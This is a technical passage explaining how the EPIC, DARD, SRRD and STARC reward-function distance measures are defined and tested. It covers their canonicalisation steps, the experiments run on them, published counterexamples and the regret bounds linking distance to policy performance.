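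EPIC was also fast to estimate. The method canonicalises the rewards on a sample of transitions, using a second sample for the averages, then computes the correlation. A quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. NPEC took over eight hours and was much less precise. Training policies on the rewards would have taken over four hours.

ERC did better than EPIC in one case, a simulated one-legged robot with rewards for running or doing backflips, either forwards or backwards. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they were unrelated. ERC gave smaller distances when the two rewards favoured the same direction.

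### Does the distance predict returns?

In the main experiment, a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data generated by the true reward: one by regression on reward values, one from preference comparisons, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the technique that had trained a good policy alongside a reward that failed on new policies. They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

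They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward using three coverage distributions: random behaviour, expert behaviour, and a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained nine policies from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them by the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
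|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The EPIC distances of the four learned rewards from the true reward changed by less than a factor of two between coverage distributions, and the ranking of the rewards stayed the same. NPEC and ERC were much less stable. The NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the states-only AIRL reward as for the preference-based one with random behaviour, but twice as large with expert behaviour. The same ratio for ERC fell from 22 to 1.5.

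With two of the three coverage distributions, Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did, because random behaviour rarely reaches the spot with the extra reward and an expert almost never does. Yet policies trained on Mirage were among the worst. The third distribution, the mixture, revealed the error because it often gets past the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy on it, can detect errors only on the transitions it visits.

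With the mixture, EPIC separated the good rewards from the bad ones in both the original maze and the changed one, where a policy suited to the original would run straight into the wall. It ranked rewards within each group less reliably. Mirage and the states-only AIRL reward were about equally far from the true reward, but policies trained on Mirage did worse. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference-based reward earned higher returns than those trained on the true reward, so some of the differences in return must come from training rather than from the rewards. The experiment compared only a few rewards on one simple task, though EPIC also tracked regret closely as the reward models improved during training.

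Skalse and colleagues tested EPIC on many more rewards. They compared 49,152 pairs in small random environments, and EPIC's correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778. The choice of measure after canonicalisation mattered a great deal. When they kept EPIC's canonicalisation but judged the size of a reward, and of a difference between rewards, by the largest entry instead of by root mean square, the correlation fell to 0.052. (In setting the size, they also weighted the entries.)

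EPIC has also helped choose which behaviour a robot should use. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) started with a simulated robot arm that had learned a range of skills, each with its own reward. For a new task, they picked the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the task's reward. On a block-pushing task, choosing a skill this way, without any trials, earned 80.2, while the best method that tried out skills before choosing one earned 75.4. On a simpler reaching task, a search that used trials earned slightly more, 97.3 against 95.9.

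*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, in contrast to these successes, found almost no relation between EPIC and policies' benchmark scores. Part of the reason may be its coverage distribution, whose transitions came from policies that were already competent, much like the expert behaviour that failed to expose Mirage. The study also measured only the best reward from each round of revision, which left out many of the bad rewards that are easiest to detect with a distance. Within single tasks the correlations were as strong as 0.4, but some were positive and others negative. A reward can also train a good policy without resembling the benchmark's reward, and in this study the scores improved without the rewards getting any closer to the benchmark's.

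### Objections

Skalse and colleagues object that the regret bound scales with the size of the rewards, ‖R‖₂, whereas normalised regret is measured relative to the range of achievable returns. The rewards can be very large even when this range is tiny, because S′-redistribution can add large numbers that average out.

For example, suppose that for the brush that cleans a dirty floor 80% of the time, the owner's reward gives 2 for sweeping and a second reward gives −2. Both rewards also add 1,000 for each successful sweep of a dirty floor and subtract 4,000 for each failure. These shared terms average zero, since 0.8 × 1,000 = 0.2 × 4,000, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the shared terms are so large that they dominate the correlation, and the EPIC distance is only about 0.0006. An agent that optimises the second reward ends up with the worst possible policy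 under the owner's reward, which is a normalised regret of 1.

The regret bound still holds. ‖R‖₂ is about 1,457 here, so the bound allows a loss of nearly 1,200, and the actual loss is 20. Skalse and colleagues proved that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment, so a small EPIC distance alone never guarantees a small normalised regret, which is what they mean when they say EPIC is not sound.

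Conversely, the EPIC distance can be large between rewards that rank all policies the same way. With the same brush, a reward of 10 for a successful sweep of a dirty floor and −30 for a failed one is equivalent to the owner's reward of 2 for each attempt. Yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.76, slightly more than between unrelated rewards. The dust reward is closer to the owner's, at 0.45, even though optimising it in this environment loses 42% of the available return.

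### The case for ignoring the dynamics

EPIC makes these errors because it does not use the transition function, so it counts rewards even for transitions that are impossible in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues left the function out because people learning a reward usually know the possible states and actions but not the transition probabilities, which may also change once the system is in use.

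This can be useful, as in the worn brush example. The distance of 0.76 overstates the difference between the two rewards while the brush works well, but it is a sign that they will favour opposite behaviour once the brush wears out. Similarly, the two rewards in the cliff example are 0.27 apart, although their best routes differ only on a slippery floor.

Skalse and colleagues reply that a distance can use the transition function of the environment where the agent will operate. Sampling transitions is enough, so one doesn't need to know their probabilities. This is a good answer when that environment is available for testing. If nobody knows where the agent will operate or how conditions will change, there is nothing to sample from, and EPIC is more useful because it doesn't depend on the transition function.

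But some of EPIC's false alarms involve rewards that rank policies the same way under every transition function. Skalse and colleagues show this with a pair of rewards that, like Skalse and Abate's, swap two amounts. If the amounts are 1 and 0.01, there are two states and two actions, and γ = 0.9, the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.76 under uniform distributions.

Canonicalisation also causes a problem when the reward is a neural network. It pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across the room in a single step. A network trained only on real movements may give almost any output for these. A single wrong output has little effect if the distributions are broad, because it is averaged with many others, but consistent errors on impossible transitions do not average out. The argument that impossible transitions may become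 possible later does not help here, since no realistic environment would let the robot teleport. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection and proposes DARD, a variant that uses the transition function to keep the comparison closer to transitions that can happen.

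## DARD and SRRD, two variants of EPIC

DARD and SRRD keep EPIC's two steps, canonicalisation and then the Pearson distance, but average over different transitions. DARD stays close to transitions that the environment allows, where learned rewards are more reliable. SRRD is designed for cases where researchers know the reward for only a small sample of transitions, and it relies mostly on transitions that such a sample is likely to contain.

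### How DARD changes the averages

DARD, short for Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, needs a transition model, which is a simulator or a learned network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* defines its canonical reward as

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a random state that follows s, and S″ is a random state that follows s′. EPIC's formula has the same structure, but it draws the random states without regard to which transitions are possible.

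| Average | Moves in EPIC | Moves in DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for leaving s′ | From s′ to any state | From s′ to a state that can follow it |
| Rewards for leaving s | From s to any state | From s to a state that can follow it |
| Last term | From any state to any state | From a state that can follow s to a state that can follow s′ |

DARD needs its last term to cancel shaping, even though there may be no action that leads from S′ to S″. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ adds γ²Φ(S″) − γΦ(S′) to the sum of the other terms, and the last term cancels this because it starts at S′ and ends at S″.

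For example, suppose a robot in a corridor of numbered squares can stay put or move one square at a time. To canonicalise the move from square 4 to square 5, EPIC may evaluate a jump from square 2 to square 90. DARD uses moves from 4 to 3, 4 or 5, and from 5 to 4, 5 or 6. Its last term pairs 3, 4 or 5 with 4, 5 or 6. Six of these nine pairs are real moves, and the other three are jumps of two or three squares. A network trained on real moves is more likely to give sensible outputs for these short jumps than for a jump of 88 squares.

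### Tests on learned rewards

DARD's developers compared it with EPIC in two simulated environments, one where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls and one where a robot arm had to reach a target. They measured each candidate reward function's distance from the true one, trained policies on each candidate, and scored those policies by the true reward. The distances below use transitions from random behaviour.

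| Reward | DARD, balls | EPIC, balls | Return, balls | DARD, arm | EPIC, arm | Return, arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, random on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression on shuffled moves | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression on real moves | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
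| Preference comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards show where EPIC's errors come from. Both trained good policies. In the balls environment, the network that learned from real moves had an EPIC distance of 0.690 from the true reward, larger than the Pearson distance of 0.642 without canonicalisation. The network that learned from shuffled moves, which pair states at random as EPIC does, had an EPIC distance of only 0.014. The researchers had made the problem severe in this environment by giving the networks inputs such as the squared distance between successive positions, which become extreme when an object appears to teleport. The robot arm networks had no such inputs, and EPIC's error was smaller, but it still ranked the preference-based reward above the regression reward, which trained far better policies.

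DARD ranked those two rewards correctly but was worse at predicting how much return they lose. The distance rose only from 0.050 to 0.064, while the return fell from 82 to 33. In another test, with 128 random mixtures of the arm's reward components, mixtures with small DARD distances generally had high returns, though the results depended heavily on whether the mixture rewarded or penalised reaching the target.

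Replacing the simulator with a learned transition model had little effect on most distances. The exception was the robot arm with transitions from an expert, where the learned model overestimated how far the arm would move near the target. This error lowered the distance for the regression reward from 0.184 to 0.143.

### When DARD misleads

DARD did badly in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC. It measured a distance of 0.195 between a regression reward and the true reward with random behaviour, and 0.480 with expert behaviour, while EPIC measured 0.015 and 0.034. DARD compares each reward with the rewards of nearby moves. One time step in the maze changes the agent's position so little that nearby moves earn almost the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward dominate the comparison. When the researchers made each step five times longer, the DARD distances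 fell to 0.016 and 0.048. They had also lengthened the steps in the robot arm environment and added a bonus for reaching the target, so DARD's good results there partly reflect conditions that suit it.

A faulty transition model can hide a difference between rewards. Collisions are rare in driving data, so a model learned from such data may never predict one. DARD might then treat two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions as equivalent, unless the transitions used for the comparison include collisions. A faulty model cannot make DARD treat rewards that differ only by shaping as different, because the potentials cancel whatever next states the model predicts.

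Skalse and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that even with a perfect transition model, DARD's canonical reward is not guaranteed to rank policies the same way as the original reward. Potential shaping adds one term that depends on s and another that depends on s′. DARD's last term depends on both together, so the canonical reward need not be a shaped version of the original.

The corridor shows that it may not. Suppose every real move earns 0, so that all policies are equally good, and the impossible jump from square 3 to square 6 has a reward of −1,000. This jump is one of the nine pairs in the last term for the move from 4 to 5. If all nine are equally likely and γ = 0.9, the canonical reward for that move is 0.9 × 1,000/9 = 100. Every other real move still has a canonical reward of 0, so going back and forth between squares 4 and 5 becomes optimal.

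Skalse and colleagues use a three-state cycle to prove that DARD can assign a large distance to rewards that express the same preferences. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1, whichever of two actions the agent takes. Two rewards are both 0 for these moves, so every policy earns 0 under both. They differ only on impossible moves, where one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the DARD distance between them is still 0.998, almost the maximum.

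This counterexample depends on the transitions chosen for the final comparison. Skalse and colleagues draw the two states independently, which includes impossible moves. The DARD experiments used recorded moves. With recorded moves alone, both canonical rewards in the cycle are 0 everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. But using recorded moves does not solve the problem in general, because the move from 4 to 5 in the corridor is possible.

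DARD was introduced without a proven regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues worry that regret could therefore be large even when the DARD distance is modest. The kitchen with the 80% brush shows that this can happen. Its two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders but share large payoffs for success and failure, and they were 0.0006 apart under EPIC. Their DARD distance under uniform distributions is also below 0.001, because DARD removes shaping but not S′-redistribution.

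In the test on pairs of rewards in small random environments, DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782, hardly better than EPIC's 0.778. Those rewards were randomly generated rather than learned, so DARD's main advantage did not apply.

### What missing transitions do to the averages

A data set may contain only a small fraction of the conceivable transitions, either because it is small or because the environment restricts movement. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, call this transition sparsity. For example, a 10 × 10 grid has 100 states and so 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions, however long it explores.

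The usual estimate of EPIC adds up the rewards in the sample but divides by the number of transitions in a complete sample, so each missing transition counts as a reward of zero. Suppose there are eight possible next states, and the potential of s is raised by 20, which lowers the reward for every move out of s by 20. The average reward for leaving s should also fall by 20, so that the two changes cancel. If the sample contains only two of the eight moves, the estimated average falls by only 5, so the canonical reward is 15 too low.

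Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this error with eight states, one action and a reward of 1 for every move. They shaped this reward 1,000 times with random potentials between −20 and 20, using γ = 0.5. The correct canonical value is always 0. The standard deviation of EPIC's estimates was 0 with a complete sample, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36, several times the size of the reward, with 77% missing.

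DARD's estimates varied less, because it needs transitions from only a few neighbouring states. But its last term still requires transitions that the sample may lack. Its averages also depend on which neighbouring transitions are in each sample, so two samples of the same reward can give different results.

One can instead divide by the number of transitions present. Nyanhongo and colleagues found that this generally improved the estimates when data were scarce. Dividing this way does not remove all the shaping, because the averages for different states then cover different next states, whose potentials need not cancel.

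### How SRRD cancels the shaping

SRRD, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, starts from the averages in EPIC and DARD and adds four terms to remove the potentials that remain. Its canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the non-final states that follow s′, and S₂ contains the non-final states that follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all transitions in the sample, and S₄ contains the states that follow those in S₃. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The table shows what each term contributes if the reward is shaped with a potential Φ.

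| Term | Contribution from shaping | Does the second state follow the first? |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes |
| γR(s′, A, S₁) | γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(s′) | Yes |
| −R(s, A, S₂) | Φ(s) − γΦ(S₂) | Yes |
| −γR(S₃, A, S₄) | γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄) | Yes |
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁) | Yes |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | γΦ(S₂) − γ²Φ(S₆) | Yes |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γ²Φ(S₆) − γΦ(S₃) | Sometimes |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | γ²Φ(S₄) − γ³Φ(S₅) | Sometimes |

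Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel if no rewards are missing. Like DARD's last term, the last two terms pair some states that never follow one another. But S₂ is part of S₃, and S₁ is part of S₄, so the sample should contain at least some of the moves these terms need.

Nyanhongo and colleagues derived upper bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. They assume that two samples contain the same transitions, including nearly all those the dynamics allow, and that their rewards differ only by shaping. Let M be the largest absolute potential and Z the largest absolute unshaped reward. The remaining shaping, divided by an upper bound on the size of the canonical reward, is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

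This ranking is weaker evidence for SRRD than it appears. The proof allows up to 2M of remaining shaping for all three distances. The results differ because the proof divides 2M by 2Z for EPIC, 3Z for DARD and 6Z for SRRD, based on how many terms remain in each formula. A formula with more terms can produce a larger canonical reward, but it doesn't always do so. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may not hold in practice.

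They also proved a regret bound for SRRD:

32K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ)

This bound has the same form as EPIC's but is twice as large, because the canonical reward combines eight terms instead of four. The proof requires S₃ and S₄ to have the same distribution. The canonical reward is then a shaped version of the original, since no added term depends on both s and s′, and the objection to DARD's last term does not apply. But the distributions can differ in a task with a beginning and an end, because the first state may appear only in S₃ and the final state only in S₄.

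The proof also treats all the sets of next states as identical, as they would be if every state could lead to every other. In that case SRRD, DARD and EPIC give the same canonical rewards. The bound therefore offers little assurance about sparse samples, which are the reason for using SRRD.

### Tests of SRRD

The experiments support SRRD better than the theory does. Nyanhongo and colleagues took samples from a reward and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always zero. They used a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified version of the bouncing balls environment, with between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy. At low coverage, SRRD came closest to zero, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the samples covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions no matter how many runs there were, and EPIC did little better than a baseline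 without canonicalisation.

SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing mainly by shaping. Adding random noise to the shaped reward reduced this advantage. With noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the distances performed about as badly as a comparison without canonicalisation. Estimating the missing rewards by regression helped when the reward was a simple polynomial, but generally hurt when it was sinusoidal or random.

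Another test, on a 15 × 15 grid, compared differently shaped samples of a single learned reward. The correct distance was again zero, but SRRD gave about 0.58 even when every feasible transition was included. With smaller samples from various policies, SRRD gave between 0.56 and 0.64, while EPIC and DARD gave between 0.63 and 0.70, close to the 0.71 expected for unrelated rewards. An SRRD distance of 0.6 on sparse data therefore does not prove that two rewards express different preferences.

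The distances can still help tell agents apart. Nyanhongo and colleagues computed rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then used the distances to match each reward to the agent it came from. Their classifier gave each reward the most common label among its nearest neighbours. They tried four kinds of reward in each of seven domains, including the strategy game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24.

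In a simulated drone battle, SRRD identified the agent 78.3% of the time with one type of learned reward, compared with 65.1% for DARD and 63.7% for EPIC. Most gains were much smaller, and the median improvement over EPIC was just over two percentage points. Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones trained policies on the rewards, so they don't show how well SRRD predicts regret.

SRRD and DARD also take more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to canonicalise and 1,000 state–action pairs for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of a million reward evaluations, and the other two need up to a billion.

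### Choosing between the three

DARD suits a learned reward when a good simulator exists, the agent will operate under the same dynamics, and neighbouring moves earn clearly different rewards. SRRD can take its next states directly from recorded transitions, so it can be used on game histories or medical records, where a simulator and further data may be unavailable. When transitions are plentiful and the reward has meaningful values for all of them, as a hand-written formula does, EPIC is simpler and has a regret bound that holds under any dynamics.

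The choice is harder if the environment changes. If someone later installs a conveyor belt from square 2 to square 90 of the corridor, the reward for that jump starts to matter. DARD can include the jump if its transition model includes the belt, but SRRD cannot if its sample comes from before the change. EPIC includes the jump from the start, as Gleave and colleagues intended, but a neural network trained on single steps may give an arbitrary reward for it.

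## STARC metrics and the link between distance and regret

EPIC, DARD and SRRD are designed to remove potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, which is one reason they can inaccurately measure how similarly two reward functions rank policies.

In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) criticised EPIC and DARD as ad hoc designs that consider only some of the relevant changes to a reward. They proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC. All three then worked on STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that ignore exactly the differences between rewards that leave the policy ordering unchanged.

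### The three steps

The first step applies a canonicalisation function c. Skalse and colleagues require c to be linear and to change a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution. Two rewards must also have the same canonical form if and only if they differ only in these ways. The rewards that shaping and redistribution can add form a linear subspace, so c in effect removes its dimensions.

The second step divides the canonical reward by its length, so that scale no longer matters. Any norm n can measure the length. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The result is the standardised reward

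s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R))

If a reward gives every policy the same return, its canonical form is zero, and it stays zero.

The third step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards:

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂))

Here m must be an admissible metric, meaning it always lies between two fixed positive multiples of some norm. Straight-line distance and the angle between the two vectors both qualify.

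Skalse and Abate's standard version uses the L2 norm in the second step and half the straight-line distance in the third. This gives the same formula as EPIC, D = sin(θ/2), but θ is now the angle between the new canonical rewards. Oddly, a reward under which all policies are equally good is 0.5 from every other kind of reward, which is closer than the 0.71 between unrelated rewards.

### Two ways to canonicalise

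Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) is the easier canonicalisation to compute. It uses a fixed policy π, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for both rewards. Let V^π(s) be the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows π. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

where S′ is a random next state drawn from the environment's transition function. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. The value function removes shaping, because shaping with a potential Φ lowers V^π(s) by exactly Φ(s), and the two changes cancel. The canonical reward is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

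In the kitchen with the perfect brush and γ = 0.9, let π be the policy of never sweeping. Under the owner's reward, an hour of sweeping followed by rest gains 2 on either floor. Under the dust reward, it gains 1 on a dirty floor and 0 on a clean one. In the order used earlier (sweep dirty, rest dirty, sweep clean, rest clean), the canonical rewards are (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). These vectors are 45° apart, so D is 0.38.

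If π instead chooses each hour's action by coin toss, the canonical rewards become (1, −1, 1, −1) and (0.275, −0.275, −0.225, 0.225). Sweeping a clean floor now counts as a loss under the dust reward, because it delays the next chance to sweep up dirt. The angle grows to 84° and D to 0.67.

The second canonicalisation maps R to the shortest reward that differs from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution. For the L2 norm this reward is unique, and an orthogonal projection finds it by removing the part of R that lies in the subspace of rewards with no effect on the policy ordering. The shortest version of the owner's reward is (0.06, −1.05, 1.05, −0.06), with a length of 1.49 instead of 2.83. For the dust reward it is (0.25, −0.28, −0.22, 0.25). The angle between them is 86° and D is 0.68.

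This minimal canonicalisation gives tighter regret bounds and is convenient in proofs. VAL is more practical in large environments, where researchers can estimate it from samples.

Both methods correct EPIC's errors with the 80% brush. The two opposed rewards that share large payoffs for success and failure are now at distance 1, because the shared payoffs average out in the first step. The reward of 10 for a successful sweep and −30 for a failed one is at distance 0 from the owner's reward.

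### Soundness and completeness

Suppose R₁ is the true reward, and someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it limits the true return that this replacement can lose. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

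Dividing both sides by the range of true returns gives a limit on normalised regret of U times the distance.

A distance is complete if a large value implies that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that any two rewards have at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

If two rewards each give all policies the same return, completeness also requires the distance between them to be zero. A small distance under a sound metric means that worst-case regret is low, and a large distance under a complete metric means that it is high. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric is sound and complete, while EPIC is neither.

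The regret in these definitions is the worst case over all pairs of policies, which can be much larger than the regret of the best policy for R₂. In the kitchen, always sweeping earns 20 under the owner's reward and 1 under the dust reward. A robot that never sweeps a clean floor and sweeps a dirty one only 11% of the time also earns 1 under the dust reward, but 2 under the owner's. Switching from the first policy to the second loses 18 out of a possible 20, so the worst-case regret is 0.90. The best policy for the dust reward has a regret of only 0.47.

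### Rewards as directions over the polytope

The vector η^π₁ − η^π₂ gives the differences in frequencies between two policies and is parallel to the polytope of occupancy measures. Any part of the reward perpendicular to the polytope therefore has no effect on which policy earns more. The orthogonal projection removes exactly this part, leaving a vector parallel to the polytope. In the kitchen example, the projected rewards are vectors in the plane of a triangle. The projected angle θ is the angle between two projected rewards.

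The link with regret is easiest to see if the polytope is a ball. Two policies tie under R₂ if the line between them is perpendicular to the R₂ arrow, but their returns under R₁ can differ by up to sin θ times the range of true returns. If θ is more than 90°, R₂ ranks the truly worst policy above the truly best, so the worst-case regret is 1. At every angle, the worst-case regret in a ball is between D and 2D.

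A real polytope has corners, so these figures are only approximate. The dust reward's projected angle from the owner's reward is 86°. At that angle, a ball would give a worst-case regret of almost 1, but the actual figure is 0.90. The altered reward from earlier, which gives −1 for sweeping a dirty floor and 2 for sweeping a clean one, is at 47°, where a ball would give 0.74 and the actual figure is 0.64.

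### How the proofs work

The soundness proof begins much like the proof of EPIC's regret bound. If the standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, and R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then π₁ can beat π₂ under the standardised R₁ by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by n(c(R₁)) converts the loss back to the original units.

The last step of the proof is to compare n(c(R₁)) with the range of true returns. This range is a norm on canonical rewards, because it is zero only for rewards that give all policies the same return, and canonicalisation maps every such reward to zero. Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other, so n(c(R₁)) is at most a constant times the range. The same argument fails for EPIC, whose canonical rewards can have a large norm even when the range of returns is zero.

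The completeness proof first shows that a large distance implies a large angle between the standardised rewards. Projecting them onto the polytope's dimensions may reduce the angle, but only by a bounded factor, because no two canonical rewards have the same projection.

Since the polytope has volume in its own dimensions, it contains a ball of diameter ε. The plane through the ball's centre parallel to the two projected arrows cuts the ball in a circle. Two opposite points on this circle correspond to policies with equal return under R₂, and their true returns differ by ε · sin θ times the length of the R₁ arrow. A second comparison of norms converts this difference into a fraction of the range of true returns.

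Skalse and colleagues use tied policies at every angle, but this fails when the rewards are exact opposites, because policies that tie under one then also tie under the other. An easy fix for angles above 90° is to use the policies at the two ends of the circle along the direction of the R₁ arrow, which R₂ ranks in the wrong order.

### Unique up to constant factors

If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, the worst-case normalised regret is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. The distances are therefore bilipschitz equivalent. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between rewards, and that nobody should expect a substantial improvement.

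This conclusion is too strong, because constant factors can change which of two rewards is closer to a third. The table compares the dust reward and the altered reward with the owner's reward under three STARC metrics.

| | Dust reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| D, VAL with never sweeping | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| D, VAL with coin tosses | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| D, orthogonal projection | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.90 | 0.64 |
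| Regret of the best policy | 0.47 | 0 |

The first metric ranks the dust reward as closer to the owner's reward than the altered reward is, although the dust reward is worse by both measures of regret. The other two metrics rank the altered reward as closer.

The theorems also put no limit on the constants, which depend on the environment. Suppose a robot makes a single decision and then stops. The decision is a routine choice with probability 0.9999 and an emergency otherwise. Two reward functions agree about the emergency, giving 1 for one action and −1 for the other. They disagree about the routine choice, where one gives 0.01 for the first option and −0.01 for the second, and the other does the reverse.

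The emergency accounts for nearly all the length of both reward vectors, so the projected angle is about 1° and D is only 0.01. But emergencies are so rare that the routine choice accounts for nearly all the expected return, and an agent that optimises the wrong reward loses 99% of the available return. U must be at least 99 to cover this pair. Making emergencies rarer and the routine rewards smaller increases the required U without limit.

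L can be just as extreme. Suppose all the rewards in this example are 1 or −1, and the two reward functions agree about the routine choice but disagree about the emergency. D is then 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards, but the worst-case regret is only 0.0002. A given value of D therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of regret across environments.

One STARC metric avoids this problem by using the range of returns as the norm in both the second and third steps. Returns under each standardised reward then have a range of 1, and the distance is the range of returns under s(R₁) − s(R₂). If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, any advantage of π₁ over π₂ under s(R₁) comes from the difference between the two standardised rewards, so it cannot exceed the distance. U is therefore 1 in every environment, and a similar argument shows that L can always be 1/2.

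This metric ranges from 0 to 2. It gives 1.28 for the dust reward and 0.76 for the altered one. In the emergency example, it gives 1.98 for the pair with D = 0.01. The drawback is that computing it requires finding the best and worst policies for both rewards and for their difference.

### The test in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on the 49,152 pairs of rewards mentioned earlier. One measure was regret itself, and the others combined different canonicalisations, norms and metrics. The pairs came from 192 random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, in which each action usually led to one of about five states. Two random rewards are almost always nearly orthogonal in a space this large, so to include more similar pairs, the researchers moved from one random reward to another in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the result of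 each step.

The table shows how well the distances correlated with regret. The first two columns use the same norm for the second and third steps. The last two show the best and worst results among all versions that included the second step. Some of these versions weight transitions by their probability. "VAL, shaping only" leaves out the average over next states, so it does not remove S′-redistribution and is not a STARC metric.

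| Canonicalisation | L2 | L1 | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

VAL clearly does better than EPIC and DARD when all three use L2 norms, as the original EPIC and DARD do. Based on the squared correlations, VAL with L1 norms accounts for 76% of the variation in regret, and standard EPIC for 61%.

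But the highest score, 0.876, comes from a distance that does not remove S′-redistribution, and the best version of DARD also beats VAL with L2 norms. Both that distance and DARD weight transitions by their probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution, because it ignores impossible transitions and reduces the influence of very unlikely ones.

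VAL's clearer advantage is that it depends less on the choice of norm. Its lowest correlation is 0.707, while the other canonicalisations fall to almost zero with some combinations. Even so, 0.707 to 0.873 is a wide range for distances that are all equivalent up to constant factors. Skipping the second step reduces VAL's correlation to between 0.14 and 0.17.

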